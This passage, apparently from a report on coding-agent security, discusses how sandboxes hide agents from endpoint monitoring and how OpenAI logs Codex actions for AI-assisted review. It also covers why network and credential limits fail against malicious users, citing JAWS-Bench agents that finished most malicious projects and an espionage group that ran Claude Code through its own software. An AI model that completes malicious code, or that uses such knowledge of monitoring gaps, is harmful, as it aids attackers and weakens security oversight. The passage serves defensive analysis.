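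Isolation can also interfere with other defences. Many companies run software on employees' computers that watches for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork noticed that its virtual machine appears to this software as a single process whose contents it can't inspect. Anthropic lets administrators export records of what the agent did, but concedes that reading them afterwards is not the same as monitoring the agent live.

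*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company uses such records when its own staff use Codex. They include the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and the network connections that Codex allowed or blocked. When ordinary security software raises an alert about Codex, an AI system reads these records to judge whether the agent was doing what the user wanted, and passes its analysis to the security team. The records are also sensitive because prompts can contain source code. Codex leaves out the text of prompts by default, but OpenAI chose to include it.

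### Users who want harmful code

All these measures protect the systems around the agent, but they don't stop a malicious user from copying harmful code out of the sandbox and running it elsewhere. In JAWS-Bench, the agents had restricted network access and still completed most of the malicious projects they received. A sandbox may even help a malicious user by protecting their computer while the agent tests the program.

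Narrow credentials don't help either if the user plans to attack with passwords obtained some other way. Network limits can stop an agent from attacking other computers directly, but only if the user can't change them. An AI company can enforce such limits on agents that run on its own servers. But the espionage group ran Claude Code through software it had built, so it could choose what the agent could reach.
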